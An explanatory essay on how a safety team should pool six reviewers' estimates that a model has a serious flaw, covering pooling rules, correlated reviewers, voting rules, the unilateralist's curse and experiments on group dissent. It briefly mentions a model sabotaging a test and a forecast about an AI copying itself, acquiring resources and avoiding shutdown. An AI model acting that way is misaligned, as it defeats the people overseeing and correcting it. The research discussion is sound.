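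Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, classified the proposed solutions and surveyed the theory behind them. Much of the later criticism concerns linear pooling, because it is the most popular method. Easwaran and colleagues object that its results can depend on the order in which you hear people's opinions. Someone at 30% who averages with a colleague at 50%, and then with one at 80%, ends at 60%. If she hears from them in the other order, she ends at 52.5%.

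They also object that averaging can make two events dependent even when everyone thinks they are independent. Suppose you think two coins each have a one-third chance of landing heads, your friend thinks two-thirds, and you both think the tosses are independent. If you average your probabilities for the four possible outcomes and then see the first coin land heads, your probability of heads on the second rises from 1/2 to 5/9. For a safety team, the coins could be two safeguards that every reviewer expects to fail independently. But the result isn't clearly a mistake. If you think that either you or your friend is right about both coins, heads on the first is evidence that your friend is right, which makes heads on the second more likely.

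The correct method in principle is to treat the six estimates as evidence and ask how likely you were to hear them if the flaw exists and if it doesn't. Easwaran et al. accept this standard but doubt that people can meet it. With two colleagues and two yes-or-no questions, you would need opinions about more than 300,000 combinations, even if your colleagues gave probabilities only in multiples of 10%. Simple pooling rules avoid this work, but no rule that uses only the six numbers can be right in general, because the same numbers can come from very different evidence.

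### When agreement should strengthen a view

Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% confident that she has calculated the right dose. She asks an equally good colleague to work it out separately, and he is 96% confident in the same dose. Averaging the two figures would lower her confidence to 96.5%, even though his agreement should raise it.

Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule that does this, which they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". For two people with probabilities p and q, it gives:

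pooled probability = pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Upco is equivalent to multiplying the two people's odds, which raises the doctor's confidence to 99.9%. It still gives both people equal weight, since swapping their estimates doesn't change the result. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains the rule as adding the other person's evidence to your own.

Applying the basic rule directly to the six reviewers means multiplying their odds, which puts the chance of a flaw at an absurd 1 in 22 billion or so. The rule treats 50% as the estimate of someone who knows nothing, so each 1% estimate counts as strong new evidence against a flaw. But the reviewers may all have started near 1% because severe flaws are rare, in which case the calculation counts that shared background knowledge repeatedly.

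Easwaran and colleagues correct for this with an example about the weather in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. If three friends each say that Saturday has an 80% chance of being sunny, none of them has learned anything about Saturday. You should therefore divide out the shared starting point, so that only what each person has learned since then counts. For n people, the corrected rule is:

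pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) ÷ (starting odds)^(n − 1)

The pooled estimate for the six reviewers depends on what each of them believed before reading the logs. If they all began at 1%, the pooled estimate is 30%, because only the sixth reviewer found any evidence. If they all began at 2%, it is 1.3%, because each of the other five found some evidence against a flaw. If they all began at 5%, it is about 0.01%. The team therefore needs to know each reviewer's earlier estimate before it can pool the six numbers.

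The corrected rule assumes that the reviewers gathered separate evidence after agreeing on a starting point. Six people who read the same logs haven't done that, so the team shouldn't take the 0.01% literally. But the 30% is reasonable in one realistic case. Suppose all six agreed on 1%, and then only the sixth reviewer spent another week testing the model. She now knows everything the others know and more, so they should adopt her estimate if they trust her to judge the evidence.

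It matters even more if a second reviewer shares her concern. Suppose two reviewers both start at 1% and separately reach 30% using different evidence. Averaging their estimates still gives 30%, but the corrected rule gives 95%, because evidence strong enough to move one person from 1% to 30% has turned up twice. A team with one dissenter should therefore find out whether anyone else has independently become worried.

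The same approach helps with a reviewer who is always pessimistic. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a basketball fan who overrates his team, so you treat his 60% estimate that they will win as no evidence either way. If the sixth reviewer says 30% about every model, her 30% for this one shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Her colleagues need to establish her pessimism from her past estimates, because Christensen's independence principle rules out inferring it from the estimate in dispute.

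### How many independent reviewers there are

Most teams fall between five separate analyses and one analysis that four people copied. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that in these cases a group of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones.

The simplest version assumes that everyone's errors are equally large and that every pair of people has the same correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 means that their errors always match. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. With correlation, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n times the variance of a single estimate. So the number of independent people that the group is worth is:

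n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the five reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, they are worth 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5 independent reviewers. Adding more equally correlated reviewers hardly helps. A hundred would be worth 1.66, and no number could be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call this result surprising and try to make it intuitive.

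Now suppose the sixth reviewer's errors are independent of the other five's. If the team gives the five a combined weight of 1.5 and her a weight of 1, the average rises from 5.8% to 12.7%, and the geometric mean of the odds rises from 1.9% to 4.4%. Both are now above 3%. The median stays at 1%.

She gains this extra weight only if she is less correlated with the five than they are with each other. If all six read the same logs with the same tools, and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, equal weights are right again and the average goes back to 5.8%. The team should therefore ask what she did differently, such as whether she wrote her own tests or looked at transcripts from an earlier version of the model.

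The 0.6 is only an illustration. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports that fields differ widely in how much their experts agree with each other. Experts can also agree because they are all correct, so agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated. To measure that correlation, a team would need a long record of its reviewers' mistakes, which it won't have for rare and severe flaws. It can still make a rough guess based on how much the reviewers' data, methods and training overlap.

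### The cost of being wrong

Where does a threshold like 3% come from? The simplest rule is to delay if the probability of harm multiplied by its cost is greater than the cost of the delay. Dividing both sides by the cost of the harm gives the threshold:

delay if probability > cost of delay ÷ cost of harm

Suppose the flaw would cause $1 billion of harm, and a delay would cost $30 million and let the team find and fix the flaw. The threshold for delaying is then 3%. The company should delay if it uses the unweighted average (5.8%), and release if it uses the geometric mean (1.9%) or the median (1%).

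The choice of pooling rule affects the decision only if the threshold falls between the figures the rules give. If the harm were a thousand times as bad as the delay, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the company should delay even if it ignored the sixth reviewer. If the harm were only five times as bad, the threshold would be 20%, and none of the pooled figures would reach it. So the team should compare the harm with the delay before it argues about pooling rules. For a catastrophic flaw, it may be more useful to ask why five people who each think there is a 1% chance of it are willing to release the model.

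This calculation is crude. It puts harm and delay on a single scale, although customers or the public may suffer the harm while the company pays for the delay. It also assumes that the delay helps. If nobody has a plan for finding the flaw, waiting a month costs $30 million and leaves the probability unchanged.

### What a test can settle

Suppose the sixth reviewer designs a test that catches the flaw 80% of the time if it exists and raises a false alarm 5% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies everyone's odds that the flaw exists by 80 ÷ 5, or 16. A negative result multiplies them by 20 ÷ 95, or about 0.21. For example, the average of 5.8% is equivalent to odds of 0.062, and a positive result raises those odds to 0.99, a probability of about 50%.

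The last column of this table gives the most that it would be worth paying for the test, using the costs above and assuming that the test itself takes no time:

| Estimate used | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (also each of the five) | 1% | 14% | 0.2% | $6.3 million |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.9% | 23% | 0.4% | $12.9 million |
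| Average | 5.8% | 50% | 1.3% | $15.5 million |
| Sixth reviewer | 30% | 87% | 8.3% | $0 |

A positive result puts all the pooled figures above 3%, and a negative result puts them all below it. Before the test, the team had to choose a pooling rule to decide. Now it can agree to delay if the result is positive and release if it is negative, without anyone giving up her view about the rule or the flaw.

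Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that the person most worried about the flaw gains nothing from the test. Even after a negative result, she would put the probability of a flaw at 8.3% and still want to delay, so no result would change her decision. The five have more reason to want the test. They expect it to find nothing and would release the model without it, but a positive result could save them from a serious mistake.

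A dissenter is not being stubborn if a negative result leaves her unconvinced. If she thought there was a 30% chance of a flaw, a negative result from a test that misses one flaw in five should lower her estimate to about 8%. A second negative result would lower it to 1.9%, but only if the second test could catch flaws that the first one missed. The same test run again may miss the flaw for the same reason. To bring her estimate below 3% with one negative result, a test with the same rate of false alarms would have to catch more than about 93% of flaws.

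With the averaging rule, the answer also depends on the order of the steps. If the team averages the estimates and then updates on a positive test result, it gets 50%. If each reviewer updates her own estimate before the team averages, it gets 26%. With the geometric mean, the order makes no difference. Both 50% and 26% are far above 3%, so the team would delay either way, but with a weaker test the order could change the decision. The team should choose the order before it sees the result.

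All of this depends on everyone trusting the 80% figure. The sixth reviewer may think the flaw appears only in long conversations with real users, and the test would catch it only 20% of the time. If she is right, a negative result lowers the average only from 5.8% to 5.0%, which is still above the team's threshold. The reviewers are then disagreeing about the test rather than the model. This is often progress, because the team can plant similar flaws in other models and count how many the test finds. But if nobody can build a realistic version of the flaw, the team has to decide without a good test.

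Correlation can also make the result less decisive. If the team uses the weighted average of 12.7%, a negative result lowers the probability to almost exactly 3%.

### One objection, two objections or a majority

A team could avoid probabilities altogether and count objections. Suppose each of the six reviewers independently objects to 40% of the models that have a real flaw, and wrongly objects to 5% of those that don't. The results depend on how many objections it takes to stop a release:

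| Objections needed | Flawed models stopped | Sound models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 26% |
| 2 | 77% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 18% | 0.01% |

The top row shows a veto rule. Each reviewer misses a real flaw with probability 0.6, so all six miss it about 5% of the time (0.6⁶), and at least one objects to the other 95% of flawed models. But any of the six can also object by mistake, so the company would hold back about a quarter of its sound models. Requiring a majority of four would hold back very few sound models but let through more than four-fifths of the flawed ones.

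Requiring two objections to stop a release is a good compromise when few models are flawed. Assume again that stopping a release costs $30 million and releasing a flawed model costs $1 billion. If 1% of models are flawed, the two-objection rule costs an average of $3.5 million per model, compared with $8.6 million for a single veto. If 10% are flawed, the two-objection rule costs $26.5 million and the veto $14.7 million. The two rules cost the same when about 3.7% of models are flawed. A veto is easier to justify when flaws are fairly common, or when the harm is much greater than in this example.

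On the same figures, a lone dissenter among six independent reviewers is very slight evidence that the model is sound. Her objection multiplies the odds of a flaw by 40 ÷ 5, or 8, but each colleague who checks independently and finds nothing multiplies them by 60 ÷ 95, or 0.63. One objection and five such colleagues together multiply the odds by about 0.8. If the model were flawed, you would expect two or three of the six to object.

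If four of the five had only followed the other one, her objection would have just one real check against it, and the odds would go up fivefold. The probability would rise from 1% to nearly 5%, instead of falling to 0.8%. So before deciding what a lone objection means, the team has to find out how many of the people who didn't object looked for themselves. It should also ask the objector for evidence. These calculations treat every objection as equally strong, but a reviewer who can point to a worrying transcript has given her colleagues something they can check.

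Correlation weakens the veto most. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of flaw, and every reviewer catches 80% of the same kind and none of the other. Each still catches 40% overall, but the veto now stops only 50% of flawed models, down from 95%, and the two-objection rule also stops 50%. The majority rule improves from 18% to 45%, because reviewers now tend to notice the same flaws. Adding another reviewer with the same blind spot would achieve almost nothing under any of these rules.

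### Why people might not vote for what they believe

The table also assumes that reviewers object whenever they see a problem. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why they may not when a decision has to be unanimous. A juror may think the defendant is probably innocent, but her vote changes the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. In that case, the others have presumably seen good evidence of guilt, so perhaps she should vote to convict too. When jurors reason like this, requiring unanimity can lead to more convictions of innocent people, and in the model, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant can even increase with the size of the jury.

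A veto over a release works the same way, since the release needs everyone's approval. The sixth reviewer might reason that her objection matters only if the other five approve, and that five independent approvals outweigh her doubts. With the figures above, she would be right, because the probability of a flaw would be only 0.8%. But if everyone reasons like this, people approve models they are worried about, and their approvals stop being evidence. The company's rule, which is supposed to catch 95% of flaws, may then catch far fewer.

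Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Under the unanimity rule, many people voted to convict even though their own information pointed towards innocence, as predicted. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers could explain both results by assuming that people vote strategically but make some random errors. Under unanimity, a single vote to acquit is enough to prevent a wrongful conviction.

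The theory also changes if people can talk. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the model and finds conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly and unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other voting rule. Feddersen was less optimistic about discussion, saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (quoted in Chen, *Judging the Jury Vote*, 2002).

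Collecting estimates before the discussion also helps here, because reviewers don't yet know how the others will vote. The safety team should also tell reviewers if it plans to discount a lone objection, so that they don't discount their own doubts first.

### The unilateralist's curse

A veto lets the most worried person decide, and letting anyone act alone causes the reverse problem, because the most enthusiastic person decides. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

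Nobody in this story is selfish. Everyone wants what is best overall, but each person's estimate contains some error, and the person who acts is likely to be the one who has overestimated the benefits the most. If each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking that a harmful action is worth taking, and N people decide independently, the probability that at least one of them acts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

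Bostrom and colleagues suppose that the action's true value is −1 and that people's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would go ahead about 16% of the time. The probability that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. It rises because each extra person adds another chance of a large error, even if nobody becomes more reckless.

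They point out that the mathematics is the same when any member of a group can block an action, with the sign reversed. If a release has a true value of +1 and six reviewers with the same distribution of errors each have a veto, the probability that at least one blocks it is about 65%. This is a reason not to give every reviewer a permanent veto. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, so one cautious member is less likely to block a good release, but the company depends heavily on a few people at the top being right.

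The curse also applies to a company that wants to release a model when its competitors have held back similar ones. In another example from Bostrom and colleagues, 20 countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, and the twentieth goes ahead. If ten companies could each release an equally dangerous model, one optimistic company is enough for a release to happen. An executive who knows that nine competitors have examined the same danger and decided to wait should take that as evidence that she may be underestimating it. Their decisions are weaker evidence if they waited for commercial reasons.

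To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in these situations should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to remove the bias. They could share their information, though they may still disagree afterwards. They could also ask what they would believe if they knew they were the most optimistic person in the group, or the most pessimistic if they have a veto. In one version of the model, where the action is as likely to be good as bad, a person should act only if her estimate of its value is above 0.54 when two people are able to act, or above 1 when four are.

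People can instead keep their beliefs and defer only in their actions, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The sixth reviewer could then keep her 30% estimate, record it and accept the group's decision. One way to defer is to follow a majority vote, which performs very well in the paper's simulations.

That seems to conflict with the table above, in which a majority of four catches only 18% of flawed models, but the two cases involve different kinds of judgment. In the simulations, people are equally likely to overestimate or underestimate an action's value, so their errors tend to cancel out. Reviewers looking for a rare flaw usually miss it, so a majority will rarely catch it. A team can therefore take the curse seriously and still stop a release after two objections.

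The costs of errors are often unequal too. Bostrom and colleagues say that the problem is worse when an action can't be undone. A company can lift a veto after two weeks of tests, but it can't recall a model once outsiders have copies. So it makes sense to let one reviewer impose a short delay but require more than one person's judgment for an irreversible release.

Going public is harder to judge. A reviewer who gives the test results to a newspaper is also acting alone, and usually can't take it back. If fifty colleagues have stayed silent after seeing the same results, she should consider whether she has misread them. Bostrom and colleagues describe how staff at the magazine *The Progressive*, who believed that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb was fuelling the Cold War, worked out the bomb's design and published it. Four governments were thought to know the design already, and each had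 chosen to keep it secret.

But following the principle would also have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, since much of what people now regard as progress began with someone defying the majority. The essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the relevant group of voters might include outsiders. In Ellsberg's case, many outsiders would have wanted to know what the papers revealed.

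They also admit that the principle can do harm if a group already discourages people from acting alone. The silence of the reviewer's fifty colleagues is strong evidence against her if they think the results are harmless, but very weak evidence if they are afraid of losing their jobs. She can reduce the risk of a mistake by first taking the results to a regulator or to someone inside the company who has the power to act, because either could check her judgment before the information becomes public.

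## Experiments on groups with a dissenting member

The rules in the last section work only if people report what they believe and take some notice of each other. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested how well groups do this. Most of the experiments use questions with known answers, so the researchers can tell whether a dissenter was right and whether hearing her helped the group.

### How people weigh another person's opinion

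In a typical study of advice, people estimate a quantity such as the year of a historical event, see a stranger's estimate, and then give a final answer. If the stranger is about as accurate as they are, they will usually do best by averaging the two estimates. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people stay closer to their own estimate, which is called egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice.

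On average, people in these experiments move about 30% of the way towards the adviser's view. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009) that few individuals move by that amount. People often ignored the advice completely, and at other times moved halfway.

Hearing from more people doesn't help as much as it should. Yaniv (2012) reports that people give roughly the same total weight to other people's opinions whether there are two, four or eight of them. If the sixth reviewer gives her five colleagues a combined weight of 30%, her estimate will fall from 30% to about 21%. Weighting all six estimates equally would bring it down to 5.8%. If each of the five does the same as she did, their estimates will rise from 1% to about 2.7%.

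The average of the six revised estimates is still 5.8%, because everyone has discounted everyone else by the same amount. So this bias does less harm to a team that averages its estimates than to one that waits for its members to agree. But in the experiments reported in *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (2007), people tended to give the least weight to the opinions furthest from their own, so colleagues who estimate 1% would probably give little weight to someone who estimates 30%.

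One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for other people's. Yaniv tested a way around this by asking people to estimate the calories in various foods. Some participants saw other people's estimates without being told which food they referred to, so they couldn't form an opinion first. Their final answers were more accurate than those of people who knew the food. An executive who collects the six estimates before making up her own mind might therefore weigh them better than any of the reviewers would.

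Discounting advice isn't always a mistake. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but points out that trusting the wrong person outside the laboratory can be very harmful. Unlike an adviser in the laboratory, a colleague whose bonus depends on the release might have a reason to mislead others.

People who have to reach a joint decision can also make the mistake of giving each other nearly equal weight when one of them is clearly better at the task. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, found this bias in pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China who worked on a difficult visual task. The bias persisted even when partners were told about the gap in ability or paid for joint accuracy.

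This is consistent with the research on advice. The weaker partner trusts his own judgment too much, as egocentric discounting predicts, while the stronger partner defers too much. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may do this to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a hard decision.

How much a pair gains or loses by deciding together depends on how far apart the partners are in ability. In an experiment described in *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, pairs did better than their better member only if the weaker member was at least 0.4 times as sensitive to the visual signal as the stronger. *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* tested 34 mostly well-matched pairs, which on average beat their better member by 13% in one age group and 25% in the other.

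We assume the six reviewers are peers, so near-equal weights suit them. Real teams may show the equality bias by treating everyone as a peer out of politeness. Changing how people express confidence may help. According to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, badly matched pairs stopped losing accuracy when they used a non-verbal confidence scale supplied by the experimenters instead of talking freely. However, well-matched pairs gained less from the scale than from conversation.

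### One or two people against a majority

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are the best-known studies of a lone person facing a united group. Participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, participants went along with the others about a quarter as often.

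Asch also reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that participants' errors fell to 9% when a dissenter gave an even worse answer than the majority. Even an obviously wrong dissenter made it easier for participants to say what they saw. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the basic experiment in *The Power of Social Influence* (2023) and again found an error rate of about a third.

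If one of the five reviewers has private doubts, the sixth reviewer's objection may prompt him to mention them. That could matter more than any direct effect of the objection on his estimate, since a second, independent concern can change the pooled probability a great deal.

Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux tested whether a minority could influence a majority in *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task* (1969). They showed groups of six people 36 blue slides. Two of the six were actors who called every slide green. The other four called the slides green 8.4% of the time, compared with 0.25% in groups without actors. When the actors said "green" for only two-thirds of the slides, the figure was 1.25%.

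People often cite this study to show that a dissenter should be consistent, but there are two problems with applying it to the sixth reviewer. The slides were blue, so the actors persuaded people of something false. The study also used two actors, whereas she is alone. When Moscovici and Lage tried a single consistent actor in a 1976 follow-up, people said "green" only about 1% of the time, compared with about 10% with two. On this evidence, repeating her 30% at every meeting won't do much to persuade her colleagues.

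Dissenting minorities seem to influence how people think about a problem more than what those people say about the disputed point. Wendy Wood and colleagues found this pattern in *Minority Influence* (1994), which combined the results of 97 studies. Minorities had their clearest effects on questions related to the one they had argued about.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has studied dissent for decades, considers this the main benefit of dissent. In *Creative Problem Solving as a Result of Majority vs. Minority Influence* (1983), she and Joel Wachtler asked people to find a simple shape hidden in more complicated drawings. Some heard a majority of their group pick out extra drawings, and others heard a minority do so. People tended to copy the majority. Those who heard a minority were more likely to find the shape in drawings that nobody had mentioned, whether or not the minority was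 right.

### When members know different facts

A group may also be wrong because nobody has all the relevant facts. Garold Stasser and William Titus studied this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president, one of whom had more good points than the others. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information among the members, so that each saw only some of that candidate's good points, 18% did.

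Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The group has enough information to find the right answer, but each member's share points to the wrong one. Members could solve the problem by telling each other everything they know, but they mostly talk about facts they already have in common.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information. They did better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew. Whether they met in person or communicated by computer made no difference.

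Dissent can bring those facts out. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). Each group had to choose one of four job candidates. The researchers knew each member's favourite before the discussion, so they could form groups that agreed or disagreed in particular ways:

| Favourites before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
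|---|---|
| Everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | About 7% |
| Members disagreed, but all were wrong | About a quarter |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | About 60% |

The middle row is the best evidence that a mistaken dissenter can help. Groups with dissent discussed the information more intensively and with less bias towards what members already knew in common. But choosing one of the four candidates at random would also be right a quarter of the time. Mistaken dissenters may have helped mainly by stopping their groups from settling on a bad candidate they already favoured, and correct dissenters helped far more.

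A major limitation is that the researchers designed the task so that the group's shared favourite was the wrong choice. If the favourite had been the best candidate, dissent could only have wasted time or led the group to choose someone worse. The experiment therefore shows how dissent helps a mistaken majority, but it doesn't measure how often the majority on a safety team is mistaken.

### What dissent costs

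David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways of running a meeting in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). Groups of MBA students analysed a business case by seeking consensus, by having some members criticise a proposal, or by debating two opposed plans. Criticism and debate both led to better recommendations than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

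Outside the laboratory, disagreement about the work has no reliable effect on how well teams perform. Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn combined 116 studies in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (2012) and found an average correlation close to zero between the two. Personal hostility was linked to worse performance. Disagreement about the work did less harm, and sometimes seemed to help, when it didn't come with hostility. A team can therefore lose the benefit of a dissenter's objection if she or her colleagues take the disagreement personally.

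Dissent also takes time. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington had mock juries of 12 deliberate under different voting rules. Juries that had to be unanimous took about 138 minutes on average, compared with about 75 for juries that needed only eight votes for a verdict. An extra hour is a minor delay if a release could cause severe harm, and the delays that worry companies come from the tests that follow the meeting.

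### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

If even a wrong dissenter can help, a team whose members all agree might appoint someone to disagree. Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested this in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Some groups heard from a person who sincerely held a minority view. Others heard the same kind of argument from someone the experimenters had asked to play devil's advocate. Some of these latter groups didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, some knew she agreed with the majority, and some knew she believed what she was arguing.

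Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy. The result for the third kind is the most surprising, because the group knew that this devil's advocate believed what she argued. Assigning her the role seems to have been enough to weaken her effect. *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* reported a related experiment the same year, in which people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more arguments for their original opinion.

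In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey tested whether 201 employees and managers, working in groups of three, sought information that might prove them wrong or only information that supported their choice. Real disagreement within the group reduced the bias toward supporting information more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

However, Schweiger and colleagues found that groups with assigned critics did better than groups that sought consensus. The evidence suggests that an assigned critic is better than none, but not as good as someone who really disagrees.

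Companies often appoint red teams to attack a system and find its weaknesses. The experiments don't apply to most of that work, because a red team that gets a model to sabotage a test can show its colleagues the transcript, which is just as worrying if the team never expected to find it. The experiments apply more closely when someone has to argue against a release using ambiguous evidence. For that job, a company should choose the sixth reviewer over a colleague who thinks the model is safe. It also shouldn't give her less time just because it has a red team.

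### Finding a correct minority in the votes

In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to identify a correct minority. You ask people for their own answer and for the percentage of others they think will give each answer. You then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

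Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 65 out of 100 people say yes and predict, on average, that 85% will agree with them. The other 35 say no, but they know it's a common mistake and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is then:

(65 × 85% + 35 × 70%) ÷ 100 = about 80%

In fact, 65% answered "yes" and 35% answered "no". People had expected only 20% to answer "no", so the method selects "no" because it was more popular than expected, and "no" is correct. The method works here because people who know the answer also know why others get it wrong, while those who are wrong don't suspect they are missing anything.

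Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. Forecasts are a harder test because nobody knows the answer yet. In *Does the "Surprisingly Popular" Method Yield Accurate Crowdsourced Predictions?* (2020), Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tried the method on American football, basketball and the 2018 US midterm elections. It did slightly better than other methods when the researchers used only the judgments of people who had shown expertise.

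The method can also overturn a correct majority. If 80% of people give the right answer but the group predicts that 90% will, the wrong answer is surprisingly popular, so the method selects it. This is a serious problem for a team of six reviewers. Suppose five see no flaw and each predict that 5% of the team will report one, while the sixth reports a flaw and predicts 15%. The average prediction is 6.7%, but the actual share is one in six, or 16.7%, so the method selects the sixth reviewer's answer. In a small team that expects to agree, it will select the answer of almost any lone dissenter.

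The method also stops working after a discussion, because by then everyone knows how the others will vote. A team can still ask its members before the meeting to predict their colleagues' votes. If the sixth reviewer predicted that her colleagues would miss the flaw, and can explain why, she has shown that she understands their view. If her colleagues didn't expect that anyone might disagree, they may not understand her view.

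### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

All these studies are much shorter than a serious dispute over safety. The closest thing to a long experiment on persistent dissent about AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make and improve forecasts. The work began with a 2022 tournament in which 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on other forecasting questions), forecast the risks of human extinction from AI and other causes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much during four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

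Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't understood the case for worrying about AI, so the institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. They defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

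This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, usually with a moderator, where each person had to summarise the other's view. At the end, both groups could describe the other side's best arguments well.

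They still disagreed almost as much as before:

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The arguments had even less effect than this small movement suggests. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like an argument from the sceptics, about how often species had gone extinct after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and a sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

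The participants suggested about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers might change people's minds, and made forecasts on the most promising ones. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between them.

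That's less discouraging than it sounds. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect it to change much, because if she thought it had more than a 10% chance of rising above 1%, it should already be above 0.1%. The forecasts also concern an event up to 77 years away, while a safety team is usually asking about a model it can test this month. The team's crux could be something like whether the flaw appears in long conversations, and testing that might settle most of the dispute.

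Whether AI would speed up economic growth by 2030 and whether governments would require tests before release are popular topics, but neither made a difference to the median person in either group. Evidence that mattered to one group often didn't matter to the other. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics wanted to see real examples of dangerous behaviour, or of new technologies that could kill everyone.

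People also gave a lot of weight to whether their own side changed its mind. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6% if respected alignment researchers became less worried, compared with 32% if they didn't. The same news wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics' estimate would rise to 1% if superforecasters as a group became more worried, compared with 0.02% if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect those they trust to change their minds only for good reasons. This suggests that the five reviewers might learn more from seeing one of their own change sides than from another month of arguing with the sixth.

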